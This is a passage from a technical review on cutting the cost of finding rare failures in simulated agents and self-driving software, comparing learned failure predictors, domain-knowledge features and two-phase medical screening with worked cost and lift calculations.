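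The savings in time were smaller. Excluding the time to train the predictor, the search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours for driving (about 150 times faster) and 6 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid (about 770 times faster). Uesato and colleagues conclude that even in these fast simulations, running the environment takes far longer than training and using the predictor. This is true of random testing, but probably not of the filtered humanoid search. Random testing ran 110,000 humanoid episodes in 77 hours, or about 2.5 seconds each, so the filtered search's 33 episodes account for less than a minute and a half of its 6 minutes. Most of the rest presumably went on generating and scoring 330,000 candidates.

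These figures also suggest that scoring 10,000 candidates per test was the fastest of the three settings tried for the humanoid, although it didn't need the fewest tests. The median number of tests was 33 with 10,000 candidates, 11 with 100,000, and 173 with 1,000. If each candidate takes about 0.84 milliseconds, as the 6-minute total for 10,000 implies, the search would take roughly 16 minutes with 100,000 candidates per test and 10 minutes with 1,000. If each test took a minute, as it might on a physical robot, scoring 100,000 candidates would be faster than scoring 10,000 (about 26 minutes, compared with 38).

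### How many failures repay the cost of the predictor

Suppose the invented filter in the first price list cost as much to build as 10,000 evaluations, so F = 1,000,000. It saves about 93,280 on each failure found (101,000 minus 7,720). Dividing F by this saving gives 10.7, so the tester must want at least 11 failures to recover the cost. The total for 11 failures is about 1,085,000 with the filter and 1,111,000 without it. Using the filter would cost about ten times as much as random testing for one failure, but less than a fifth as much for 100.

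When the filter is good, the break-even number can be estimated as slightly more than the number of failures random testing would have found if F had been spent on it. Here, F would have paid for about 9,900 random tests, which would have found 9.9 failures. Improving the filter further hardly changes the break-even number, because even a filter that found failures at no additional cost would need to find 10 to recover F.

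If the 10,000 evaluations used to train the predictor are random tests of the system itself, the tester also finds about ten failures that can count towards the total, but evaluations of another system give the tester only the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues needed little time up front because they trained the predictor on data they had already collected while training the agents. Training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Even with this time included, finding one failure was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. By the same figures, finding ten humanoid falls would take 130 minutes instead of 770 hours, or about 355 times faster, because the training time is spread over more failures.

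A tester who isn't sure that the predictor works can limit the possible loss by running random tests alongside the filtered ones. Uesato and colleagues suggest this for estimating failure rates and say it takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. The same approach works for finding failures if the tester splits the money equally between the two methods. Splitting the number of tests equally wouldn't give the same protection, because the cost of each filtered test includes the candidates discarded to find it. With half the money going to random testing, finding a failure costs at most twice as much as with random testing alone, even if the filter is useless, apart from the cost of the predictor. With the invented filter, this protection would reduce the saving from 13-fold to 7-fold.

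### How good a predictor to buy

The break-even calculation is for a single predictor with a fixed cost, but a tester can spend more on a better predictor or less on a worse one. Engineers face a similar choice when they use a surrogate for an expensive computer model. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (Alsup and Peherstorfer, 2020) works out how accurate such a surrogate should be.

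Importance sampling estimates an average by taking more samples in some places than in others and then correcting for the difference. Here, a surrogate model determines where to sample, and the expensive model supplies the values for the correction. The total cost is mC + Mc(h), for m runs of the expensive model at cost C each and M runs of the surrogate at cost c(h) each. The parameter h is the coarseness of the surrogate, and a smaller h makes the surrogate more accurate but more costly to run.

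A poor surrogate requires a larger m to reach a given accuracy in the final estimate, so a better surrogate reduces the first term, but it increases the second. Alsup and Peherstorfer prove that, under certain conditions on how quickly these costs change, exactly one value of h minimizes the total. Their bound on m stops falling at some point even if the surrogate becomes perfect, because the method draws its samples from a bell-shaped curve fitted to the surrogate, and that curve may not match the true distribution.

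The best surrogate in their numerical examples was less accurate than engineers would normally demand, because the usual standard assumes the surrogate will completely replace the slow model it approximates. Choosing the cruder surrogate made the calculations up to about ten times faster. Their bounds on computation also show how to divide a larger computing budget between the surrogate and the slow model. In one case they analyse, where the surrogate's error and the computation it needs change at matching rates, cutting the permitted mean squared error by a factor of 100 requires about 100 times as many runs of the slow model but only 10 times as much computation for the surrogate.

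The same reasoning applies to a failure predictor, although the mathematics differs because the tester is counting failures rather than estimating an average. Suppose, for illustration, that the invented filter's recall stays at 80% and its false positive rate is inversely proportional to the money spent on training, so that the rate is 5% after spending the equivalent of 10,000 evaluations and 10% after 5,000. For a tester who wants 11 failures, the cheapest plan is to spend the equivalent of about 2,600 evaluations on training and accept a false positive rate of 19%. The total cost is about 540,000, half of what it was with the predictor that had a 5% false positive rate.

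With this flexibility, filtering takes fewer evaluations than random testing from the third failure on, instead of the eleventh. Using 10,000 evaluations for training would be best for a tester who wanted about 160 failures. Under this assumption, the best training budget grows with the square root of the number of failures wanted, so a tester who wants 100 times as many failures should use 10 times as many evaluations to train the predictor. Real predictors won't follow such a neat curve, and a tester usually doesn't know the curve in advance.

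### Two-phase screening in medicine

Epidemiologists have studied almost the same problem for decades. They often want to find or count people with a rare disease when a reliable diagnosis is expensive but a questionnaire is cheap. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced *two-phase sampling* for this in 1938, according to *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021). Researchers collect cheap information on many people and use it to choose who gets the expensive measurement. In 1970, Tenenbein worked out how large each phase should be for a given cost and precision, according to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

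*Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) describes a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county. Interviewers took a questionnaire to people's homes, and a neurologist then examined only the people whose answers suggested a disorder. In the terms used for testing, reaching a household costs g, giving the questionnaire costs d and the neurologist's examination costs e.

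Kalton and Anderson also report two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. The second phase should cost at least 6 times as much per person as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. The proportion of false negatives in the screening should also be below a quarter of the disease's prevalence, which amounts to a recall of at least about 75% if the screening test flags only a small share of people.

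Both rules are much stricter than the cost condition for failure search. If candidates cost nothing to generate, the invented filter saves money once an evaluation costs 1.34 times as much as a score. A filter can also save money with recall far below 75%. At the first set of prices, a filter with 10% recall that accepts 1 candidate in 1,000 finds each failure at a cost of 12,000, about one-eighth of the cost of random testing. The tester must generate ten times as many candidates as random testing would need, but each candidate costs very little.

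Surveys need stricter rules partly because many of them have to estimate how common the disease is, and missed cases are a serious problem for those estimates. Kalton and Anderson calculated how serious, using a population in which 5% of people have a rare trait. They divided it into a group where the trait is common and a group where it is rare, then calculated how much more precise an estimate becomes if researchers sample the first group more heavily. The last column of the table converts their results into the factor by which this reduces the number of people researchers need to examine for the same precision, ignoring the cost of dividing people into groups.

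| Share of people in the first group | Share of all cases in that group | Lift | Reduction in examinations for an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 1.5-fold |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 80% | 8 | 1.6-fold |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 10-fold |

Researchers who only want to find cases can examine people in the first group and gain the full lift. If they want to estimate the number of cases, they gain close to the full lift only if the first group contains every case. If it contains 80% of them, the researchers still have to examine many people in the second group to estimate how many cases it contains, and they lose most of the advantage.

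A method that saves money when finding failures can therefore cost more than random testing when estimating the failure rate. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) considers a cheap test that correctly classifies 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it, and a definitive test that costs five times as much. When at least 10% of people have the disease, giving everyone the definitive test estimates its prevalence more precisely for the same money than using both tests.

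But suppose someone only wants to find people who have the disease, and 10% of people have it. If the cheap test costs 1, screening 100 people costs 100 and flags 26, of whom 8 are ill. Giving those 26 the definitive test, at 5 each, costs another 130, so finding each ill person costs about 29. Testing people at random with the definitive test would cost 50 per ill person found.

Other epidemiologists have found that whether two phases are worthwhile depends on the study's purpose. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) concludes that efficiency doesn't necessarily justify a two-phase design for estimating prevalence, but that the design might be worthwhile if researchers also need to find patients for a later study. Researchers have a similar need when they recruit participants for clinical trials. *Designing cost-efficient randomized trials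 by using flexible recruitment strategies* recommends doing more of the cheap pre-screening, such as asking people to rate their own symptoms, to reduce the number of intensive screenings.

Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990), in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, are more positive about estimation. They use a mathematical model to show that two phases can improve both estimation and case finding in realistic conditions, but add that the gain is sometimes too modest to justify a more complicated survey. The same caution applies to a software team, because the work of building, checking and updating the predictor belongs in F.

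Medicine has a way to avoid the definitive test, but it probably won't work for failure predictors. Bekmetjev and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes give people a cheap test twice instead, and use the disagreements to estimate how often it is wrong. The errors must be independent, meaning that a person misclassified once is no more likely than anyone else to be misclassified again. A neural network normally gives the same track the same score every time, so scoring it twice doesn't help estimate how often the network is wrong. The method can also be inaccurate for rare conditions. In one of their simulations, the true prevalence was 0.1%, but the average estimate was 3%.

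## Building the predictor on domain knowledge

A tester who understands why a system fails can build a simple predictor from that knowledge. For a self-driving car, the tester might expect longer roads to be riskier because the car has more chances to make a mistake. The tester can then run the tests with the longest roads first, without needing any earlier test results.

The engineer can also use the same knowledge to choose *features*, which are numbers that describe a setting, such as the length of the road and the radius of its tightest bend. A classifier then learns from test results how well each feature predicts failure. This takes some *labelled* tests (tests with known results), but usually far fewer than a neural network would need to learn from raw road coordinates. The engineer also needs to know less, because the classifier can learn whether long roads are more or less likely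 to cause failures, while the rule fails if they turn out to be safer.

### Predicting when a car will leave its lane

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues tried both approaches in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022). Their tool, SDC-Scissor, selects tests for lane-keeping software in the BeamNG.tech driving simulator. Each test is a single flat road in good weather with no other traffic, and the car has to reach the end without leaving its lane. They discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that gave inconsistent results.

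They tested two driving programs. BeamNG.AI comes with the simulator and can drive cautiously, moderately or recklessly. Driver.AI calculates a safe speed for each bend as v = √(μrg), where μ is the friction between tyres and road, r is the radius of the bend and g is gravitational acceleration. Both programs have access to the exact shape of the road, so they never fail by misreading a camera image.

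SDC-Scissor describes each road with 16 features. Six are the road's length, the straight-line distance between its ends, the total angle of its turns, and the numbers of left turns, right turns and straight sections. The other ten are the mean, median, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the turn angles and of the turn radii.

Logistic regression gave the most stable results of several standard classifiers trained on these features. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant, and converts the total into a probability. With 16 features, it has only 17 numbers to learn, so a small set of labelled tests can be enough to train it.

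The radius of the tightest bend was the best single predictor of failure for the moderate driver. This agrees with the physics, since halving a bend's radius lowers the safe speed by about 30%. The road's length ranked eighth among the predictors.

### How much the filter saved

The moderate driver failed 45% of its tests. To imitate a car that rarely fails, the researchers built a pool of 55 failing and 1,061 passing tests. They drew tests from it at random and ran only those the classifier flagged, until they had run a fixed number. The table shows totals over 30 repetitions.

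| | Car left its lane | Car stayed in its lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter lets through | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Filter discards | 10 | 549 | 559 |
| Total | 50 | 809 | 859 |

Precision is 40/300, or 13%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. The filter lets through 300 of 859 candidates, or 35%, so the lift is 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3. The invented track filter with a lift of 40 had the same recall but let through only 2% of candidates. SDC-Scissor's weakness is that it flags about a third of the harmless roads. With that false positive rate, its lift would stay near 2.5 no matter how rare failures became.

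In a second experiment, the researchers counted how many tests it took to find ten failures. In the pool where about 5% of tests failed, the filter needed 98.5 tests on average and random selection needed 171. The filter cut simulation time from 141 minutes to 84. This 1.7-fold saving is somewhat less than the lift of 2.3, but the pool had so few failing tests that the difference may be due to chance. In the pool where 70% of tests failed, the filter needed 11 tests and random selection needed 14. No filter could have done much better there, since the highest possible lift was 1.4.

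The researchers also generated new roads for six hours and ran the moderate driver on them. They compared random testing with two versions of the filter. One was already trained on 5,643 tests. The other started with 60 random tests and retrained on the results of each flagged test it ran.

| | Random testing | Trained on 5,643 tests | Started on 60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 472 | 405 | 378 |
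| Candidates rejected | – | 309 | 588 |
| Failures found | 195 | 265 | 256 |
| Precision | 41% | 65% | 68% |
| Recall | – | 82% | 59% |

The filters found 36% and 31% more failures than random testing. Starting with 60 tests instead of 5,643 reduced the number of failures found by only 3%, which is the study's best evidence that well-chosen features let a classifier learn from few labels. The version that started with 60 tests missed many more failures, but this mattered little because generating another road took little compute.

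### What the features cost

Training took less than a second, even on 5,643 tests, but running those tests would take roughly 72 hours at the random run's pace of about 46 seconds per test. Running 60 tests would take 46 minutes. A team that has already run thousands of tests for other reasons can reuse them, but running that many just to find a few more failures in a six-hour session would not be worth the time.

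Designing, programming and testing the features took one person a week of full-time work, which the six-hour comparison leaves out. Random testing would have needed about 8.2 hours to find 265 failures, so the filter saved about 2.2 hours. A 40-hour week would pay for itself after about 19 such sessions if an engineer's hour cost the same as an hour of simulation, but it usually costs much more. Birchler and colleagues describe the preparation as a very high initial cost that pays off only over a long period of testing. Other teams can now avoid much of this work because the tool is public.

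The researchers also connected SDC-Scissor to hardware from AICAS, a company that makes software for cars. This took about five months and produced a way to convert simulated drives into signals for the company's devices. The researchers didn't measure whether selecting tests found more failures in this setup, so the work provides no evidence about the filter.

### Are longer roads riskier?

Birchler and colleagues compared their classifiers with the road-length rule on a newer set of 3,559 tests, of which 1,334 failed. Of the tests selected by logistic regression or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), 80% failed, compared with 60% when selecting the longest roads and 42.6% when selecting at random.

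The researchers don't report how many tests each method selected, but it was probably ten. Every percentage for the rule and the classifiers is a multiple of ten, and the earlier comparison used 300 tests over 30 rounds, or ten per round. With ten tests each, 80% and 60% would mean eight failing tests against six. If both methods had a 70% chance of picking a failing test each time, the classifier would still find at least two more than the rule in about 23% of comparisons. Four other classifiers did no better than the rule, and three of them did worse than random selection. This comparison therefore gives little reason to build a classifier when a simple rule is available.

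Newer tests provide a much stronger reason. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, studied 6,122 lane-keeping tests in the same simulator, half of which failed. This time, tests on shorter roads failed more often, and length had a stronger correlation with failure (−0.71) than any other feature they selected. Running the tests with the longest roads first would have worked worse than choosing tests at random.

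The car tended to fail when a long straight section led into a sharp bend, because it reached the bend at high speed. The researchers caution that a short road isn't dangerous in itself. The roads came from three programs that search for difficult roads, so the link between length and failure may partly reflect how those programs build roads.

A classifier could learn the reversed link from the new results. A random forest using only five road features, calculated with SDC-Scissor, reached 91% precision and 87% recall. Because half the tests failed, the lift was only 1.8 out of a possible 2. But the false positive rate works out at about 8.5%, compared with 32% in the 2022 pool. If the recall and false positive rate stayed the same in a pool where 5% of tests failed, the precision would be about 35% and the lift about 7.

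These results also cast doubt on Birchler and colleagues' conclusion that features available before a run can predict failure only up to a point. The limit they found probably came from their particular data and set-up. They tried more than 700 combinations of classifier settings and added two features that measure how far a road curves away from a straight line. The best average F1 score in these trials, which combines precision and recall, was 60%. But their own untuned logistic regression had already scored about 71%, and the random forest in the 2026 study scored 89% on different roads.

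Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues report even better results, with 96% precision and 92% recall, when they add measurements such as steering movements and the use of stability control. A filter for new roads can't use these measurements, because they exist only after the car has driven the road. The measurements could help if an earlier version of the car had already driven the same roads.

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits et al., 2025) compared five selection tools on 36 sets of lane-keeping tests, 32,580 tests in all. Each tool could learn from 80% of a set before selecting from the rest. On average, 38% of randomly selected tests failed, compared with 80% of those selected by ITS4SDC, the best tool. This is a lift of 2.1, out of a possible 2.6. The averages imply that ITS4SDC found roughly 80% of the failures. Another entry, DRVN Tool, had a similar precision of 74% but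 selected an average of only 14 tests per set, compared with 68 for ITS4SDC, so it found about 10 failures per set while ITS4SDC found about 55.

### Cautious drivers and the claim of 93% accuracy

Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues (2021), in a preprint with the same title as the 2022 paper, claimed an accuracy of up to 93.4%, while the later summary gives 70%. The figures differ because the two summaries report results for different drivers. The results for each driver are the same in both versions.

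The 93.4% comes from the reckless driver, which failed 1,655 of its 1,729 tests. A filter that flagged every road would have been right 95.7% of the time, so the classifier did worse than no filter. The 70% comes from the moderate driver, whose results are far more informative.

The next table gives the results of logistic regression for each driver. The last column estimates the lift for rare failures as recall divided by the false positive rate. The published figures for the moderate driver match its 45% failure rate only if the labels "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped, so they are swapped in the table.

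| Driver | Share of tests failed | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Lift if failures were rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 43% | 87% | 41% | 2.1 |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 45% | 65% | 78% | 35% | 2.2 |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 99.6% | 83% | 7% | 12 |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 23% | 57% | 44% | 1.3 |

Birchler and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to predict for cautious drivers, which matters because a tester is most likely to need a filter for a car that seldom fails. But most of the drop in precision, from 65% for the moderate version of BeamNG.AI to 43% for the cautious one, comes from the lower failure rate. The last column is almost the same for both versions. The reckless driver's value of 12 is unreliable because it depends on only about 15 passed tests.

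The filter is only slightly better than chance for Driver.AI, which also drives carefully. This is possibly because Driver.AI already slows down for tight bends, so a bend's radius is a weaker predictor of where it will fail. If so, features based on a well-known danger may become less useful as engineers teach the car to handle it.

The researchers also trained classifiers on one driver and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on Driver.AI were right about 41% of the time on BeamNG.AI, on average, compared with 68% for those trained on BeamNG.AI. The researchers conclude that the knowledge doesn't transfer between drivers, but add that classifiers trained on BeamNG.AI did only slightly worse on Driver.AI than those trained on Driver.AI (48% compared with 49%). That is weak evidence of transfer, because a filter that labelled every Driver.AI test safe would be right 81% of the time.

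A team that replaces its driving program can therefore keep the code that calculates the features, but will probably need to retrain the classifier. The two programs here work quite differently, so a classifier might still transfer between closely related systems, such as versions of the same agent.

### Failures that experts don't expect

The main objection to using domain knowledge is that experts will direct the tests towards failures they already expect. Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, write that common ways of speeding up the search for rare failures "introduce 'expert' bias and jeopardize independent testing". Their remark, on a conference poster, is about such methods in general, and they give no example. The concern about independence is clearest when the engineers who designed the controller also choose the features. They probably designed the car to handle the dangers they thought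 of, and their tests will concentrate on the same dangers.

This can go wrong, as with the road-length rule, which would have directed testers to the safer roads in the 2026 data. A classifier trained on features has more room to find unexpected patterns, but it can't learn one that its features don't describe. For example, reordering the sections of a road can change only one of SDC-Scissor's 16 features, the straight-line distance between the road's two ends. The filter therefore gives almost the same score to a road with a sharp bend after a long straight and a road with the same sections arranged so that gentle curves slow the car before the bend.

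Engineers can add features once they know about such a pattern. In the 2021 preprint, Khatiri and colleagues scored each section of a road separately, using its shape and the shapes of the sections before and after it. For the moderate driver, a random forest caught 90% of the dangerous sections and flagged only 15% of the harmless ones. But only 4% of the sections it flagged were dangerous, so the researchers dropped the approach.

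Low precision alone would not make it a bad filter, because dangerous sections are rare. But a tester has to run whole roads, which had about 13 sections each. If false alarms were independent, nearly nine in ten harmless roads would contain at least one flagged section, so a filter would need a better way of combining the section scores. A network designed for sequences might learn the effect of section order directly, and *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) applies such a network to the task.

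Testers can also guard against expert bias by picking some tests at random instead of using the filter. This reduces the lift only slightly when the filter is weak. If a tenth of the tests run are picked at random, SDC-Scissor's lift of 2.3 falls to about 2.2, while a lift of 40 falls to about 36.

But a small random share of unfiltered tests protects well only against common unexpected failures, because it finds rare ones slowly. Suppose a type of failure occurs on 1 road in 1,000, and the filter always rejects those roads. Random testing would take 1,000 tests on average to find the failure, but a tester who leaves a tenth of the tests unfiltered would need 10,000.

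Running some tests unfiltered also provides labels for tests that a filter would reject. The version of SDC-Scissor that started on 60 random tests retrained only on roads it had flagged, so it gained no new data on the roads it rejected. This may be one reason its recall was only 59%. Birchler and colleagues later ran the rejected tests, and by their figures it had missed about 176 failures. An engineer who looked at the roads in those failed tests might find a danger that none of the 16 features describes.

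## Training the predictor on earlier evaluations

A classifier that learns from test results needs some failures among them. SDC-Scissor could start from 60 random tests because its driver failed about 41% of the time, so those tests would have included roughly 25 failures. If a car fails once in 1,000 tests, 60 random tests have a 94% chance of containing no failures.

Collecting k failures takes k/p evaluations on average, where p is the probability that an evaluation ends in failure. For the median TORCS car, 25 crashes would take 25,000 runs. For the median humanoid, 25 falls would take 2.75 million episodes, or about 80 days of simulation. Training the predictor on failures of the finished system is therefore circular for a tester who wants only one failure, because they will have found it long before they have enough examples. If the predictor needs k such failures, filtering can only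 speed up the search for later ones.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues got enough failures to train the predictor by using those of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their agents learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of episodes, and the early versions failed often. If the developers record the setting and result of each episode, the log will contain many failures, even for an agent that now fails once in 110,000 episodes.

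A failure early in training may have little to do with the setting. The agent may have been untrained, or it may have failed because of *exploration noise*, the randomness developers add to an agent's actions during training so that it tries new things. Uesato and colleagues therefore gave their predictors the stage of training and the exploration noise as inputs, alongside the setting. To score a candidate setting for the finished agent, a tester enters the final stage of training and the amount of noise that will apply in the test.

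They also used only the last 150,000 training episodes in the log for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The humanoid agents trained for just under 300,000 episodes, so this left out roughly the first third of their training.

How much of the early log to discard depends on the system. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried discarding between 5% and 80% of the log for three simulated agents: one that parks a car, one that controls a walking humanoid and one that drives around a track using camera images. The classifiers were most precise when the first 50% was discarded for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving. Discarding more removes failures that any untrained agent would have had, but leaves fewer failures to learn from.

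### Why the ranking matters more than the probability

Let f(x, θ) be the probability that version θ of the agent fails in setting x. Uesato and colleagues consider the simple case where this splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ).

Here g(x) depends only on how hard the setting is, and h(θ) only on how weak the agent is. For any two settings x₁ and x₂, the ratio of failure probabilities is g(x₁)/g(x₂), which is the same for every version of the agent.

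Suppose an early version of the car crashes on 40% of runs on a track with a tight bend and on 4% of runs on a gentler track. If the finished car crashes 100 times less often on each track, its crash rates are 0.4% and 0.04%. A predictor trained only on the early version would give scores 100 times too high, but it would still rank the tight bend first. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so it would choose the same tracks as it would with a perfectly accurate predictor. The lift would also be the same for both versions, because h(θ) appears in both the precision and the base rate and cancels out.

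Real agents won't fit the formula exactly, but the ranking still carries over as long as the settings that were harder for the earlier versions are also harder for the finished version.

A predictor trained on earlier evaluations fails when the car's training removes one kind of failure and leaves another. Suppose that early in training the car crashes on half of the tracks with tight bends and on 5% of those with long straights, while the finished car handles every bend but still crashes on 1% of the long straights. A predictor that ignores the stage of training will favor tracks with tight bends, where the finished car no longer crashes. A predictor that takes the stage as an input could learn that bends have become safe, but only if the log contains enough episodes from late in training.

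### How many failures the search found and missed

With these predictors, the searches described earlier took a median of 5 evaluations instead of 1,000 to find a driving crash, and 33 instead of 110,000 to find a humanoid fall.

The results for different values of n, the number of candidates scored for each test, also show roughly what fraction of failures the filter discards. Lift is recall divided by acceptance rate (r/a), and best-of-n has an acceptance rate of 1/n, so recall is lift divided by n. The table applies this formula to the median results for the humanoid.

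| Candidates scored per test | Tests to find a fall | Lift | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 640 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3,300 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 10,000 | 10% |

The first tenfold increase in the number of candidates scored cuts the number of tests by a factor of five, and the next cuts it by a factor of three. The gain is less than tenfold because a stricter filter discards more of the failures. With n = 10,000, the setting Uesato and colleagues used, the filter discarded about two thirds of them. For driving, with n = 1,000, the same calculation gives about 80%.

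These recall figures are approximate because they come from medians over several agents, but they still show that the predictors ranked candidates very well. To keep only one pose in 1,000 and still retain most of the falls, the predictors must have learned a lot about which poses are dangerous for the finished agent, even though it almost never falls.

Biagiola and Tonella got much smaller gains from the same kind of filter. They used each method to propose 100 settings and averaged the number of failures over ten runs.

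| | Random testing | Filter on random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |
| Track driving | 1 | 5 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that the filter found significantly more failures than random testing in all three tasks, so it must have helped slightly with the humanoid too, although the rounded averages don't show it.

Their logs were far smaller, with about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes and only 194 to 270 failures after they discarded the first 30%. Their classifier also received only the setting, not the stage of training or the amount of noise. Both differences probably reduced the lift. The maximum possible lift was also lower, since a system that fails once in 100 tests can't give a lift above 100.

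### What the training data would cost

Uesato and colleagues leave out the training episodes when they calculate savings. This is reasonable if the developers had to run those episodes anyway to produce the agent. If a tester had to run them just to train the predictor, counting them would reduce the savings.

For the humanoid, that would mean running 200,000 episodes before the search could begin. Each fall found with the filter then saves 110,000 − 33 = 109,967 episodes, so the total saved would exceed the initial 200,000 at the second fall. For driving, the tester would first run 150,000 episodes and then save 1,000 − 5 = 995 on each crash, so it would take about 150 crashes to make up for the initial episodes.

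| | Episodes to find one failure | Episodes to find ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, random testing | 110,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Humanoid, filter with purchased data | 200,033 | 200,330 |
| Driving, random testing | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Driving, filter with purchased data | 150,005 | 150,050 |

A tester who wanted to find one crash would use 150 times as many episodes as random testing. The humanoid predictor starts saving episodes much sooner because falls are so rare that random testing would take hundreds of thousands of episodes to find two. In practice, a tester could train the predictor on fewer episodes and accept a worse one, which would lower these totals.

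The data is free only if someone has kept it in a usable form. The log has to record the setting of each episode, not just the reward, and it has to define failure the same way the test does. A developer who buys a finished agent from another company without its training log has to pay for the predictor.

A log can also contain too few failures, even when collecting it takes no extra runs. Biagiola and Tonella trained agents on easier versions of their tasks and discarded the early data, which left only 17 failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log. They therefore trained a model to predict how close a run came to failure, measured for example by the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. The model then guided a search that changed random settings step by step.

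Out of 100 proposed settings, this search found 10 driving failures, while the same search guided by a pass-or-fail classifier found 3. For the humanoid, the counts were 12 and 3, and for parking both searches found 3. Near misses are more common than failures, so this is another way to avoid the circularity, but it needs a measure of how close each run came to failing.

### Replaying old failures

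A tester with a log of old failures could skip the predictor and rerun the finished system in the settings where they occurred. Uesato and colleagues compared their method with this replay, and in one case replay found no failures. Replay tests only the logged settings, so it finds no failures once the agent has learned to handle them.

Replay can still be a strong baseline. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, it found 31 failures per 100 tests, more than the filter (13) and the best version of their directed search (27). But when they tested the more robust agents trained on easier tasks, replay did no better than random testing for parking and the humanoid, with about 1 failure per 100 tests. In driving, it found 2 and random testing found 0. The near-miss model learned from the same training runs and found more failures than replay in all three tasks. Data from the old settings therefore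 still helped predict which new settings would cause failures, even though the old settings themselves mostly no longer did.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how quickly old results go out of date. They reran finished agents in thousands of settings taken from those agents' training logs for the same three tasks. The percentages in the next table are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's counts of changed results and its rounded failure rates.

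| | Old failures that failed again | Old passes that now failed | Share of current failures in the old failure list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 43% |
| Track driving | 62% | 6% | 56% |

In parking, settings that had caused a failure during training were about 90 times as likely as the others to make the finished agent fail. In the other two tasks, they were about 10 times as likely. So the finished agent's failures are clearly related to those of earlier versions. But 30% to 57% of its failures occurred in settings that an earlier version had passed, and replay would miss all of these.

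Some of the changes may be due to chance rather than training. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. We would expect this if many poses cause a fall on some runs but not others. Running the finished agent twice in each setting would show how much of the change is chance, but Xu and colleagues ran it only once.

Replay can also make a search look better than it is. Many search methods modify old failures and may end up reproducing them. In one driving experiment by Xu and colleagues, such a search proposed 50 tracks. About 37 caused a failure, but 33 of those were exact copies of tracks in the log. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier studies counted such copies as new failures. Counting copies may have inflated the results for the versions of Biagiola and Tonella's directed search that started from old failures,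 including one that found 42 driving failures per 100 tests. It doesn't affect the filter, which scores newly generated random candidates.

### Whether the ranking holds for the finished agent

Xu and colleagues also used the reruns to test whether a predictor's ranking of settings carries over from earlier versions of the agent to the finished one. They measured the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen failing setting higher than a randomly chosen passing one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. They measured this for their own predictor and for a standard network that takes only the setting as input, using both the old results in the log and the new results from the finished agent.

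| | Standard network, old results | Standard network, new results | DreamTest, old results | DreamTest, new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 65% | 68% | 83% | 82% |
| Humanoid | 71% | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| Track driving | 70% | 69% | 83% | 83% |

The rankings were about as good for the finished agents as for the versions that produced the data. The factorization would predict this, so the result is good evidence for the key assumption. But the finished agents still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the settings, so the evidence doesn't extend to an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

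DreamTest ranks better because it uses more of the training log. Most predictors learn only from the setting and the result, but the log often also records what the agent observed and did at each step. DreamTest uses these records to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold. Given a new setting, the model predicts the agent's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on. At each step, it also predicts the chance that the episode will end there and that the ending will be a failure. It does this several times for each setting and averages the results.

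Xu and colleagues tested whether the episodes mattered. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal description of the setting, without simulating any episodes. The ranking got much worse for driving and somewhat worse for parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid. They suggest that a humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it will stay upright, while whether a car fails depends on a longer series of events.

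Xu and colleagues found more failures by using the better ranking. They combined ten copies of each predictor, scored 3,000 random candidates and ran the 50 with the highest scores. They counted only failures that were not already in the log.

| | Standard networks | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Humanoid | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| Track driving | 6.4 | 12.2 |

For parking, 50 random tests found 0.5 failures on average, so DreamTest had a lift of about 13. Training one world model took 20 minutes to an hour, compared with less than 10 minutes for a standard network. Scoring the 3,000 candidates took about 30 seconds. When each test lasts tens of seconds, the extra computation is easy to justify.

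Choosing settings with high scores can also turn up many versions of the same failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Biagiola and Tonella's tool with a search for settings that are both likely to cause failure and different from each other. The search found more distinct failures than the original tool in the same three tasks.

### Failures that earlier versions could not have

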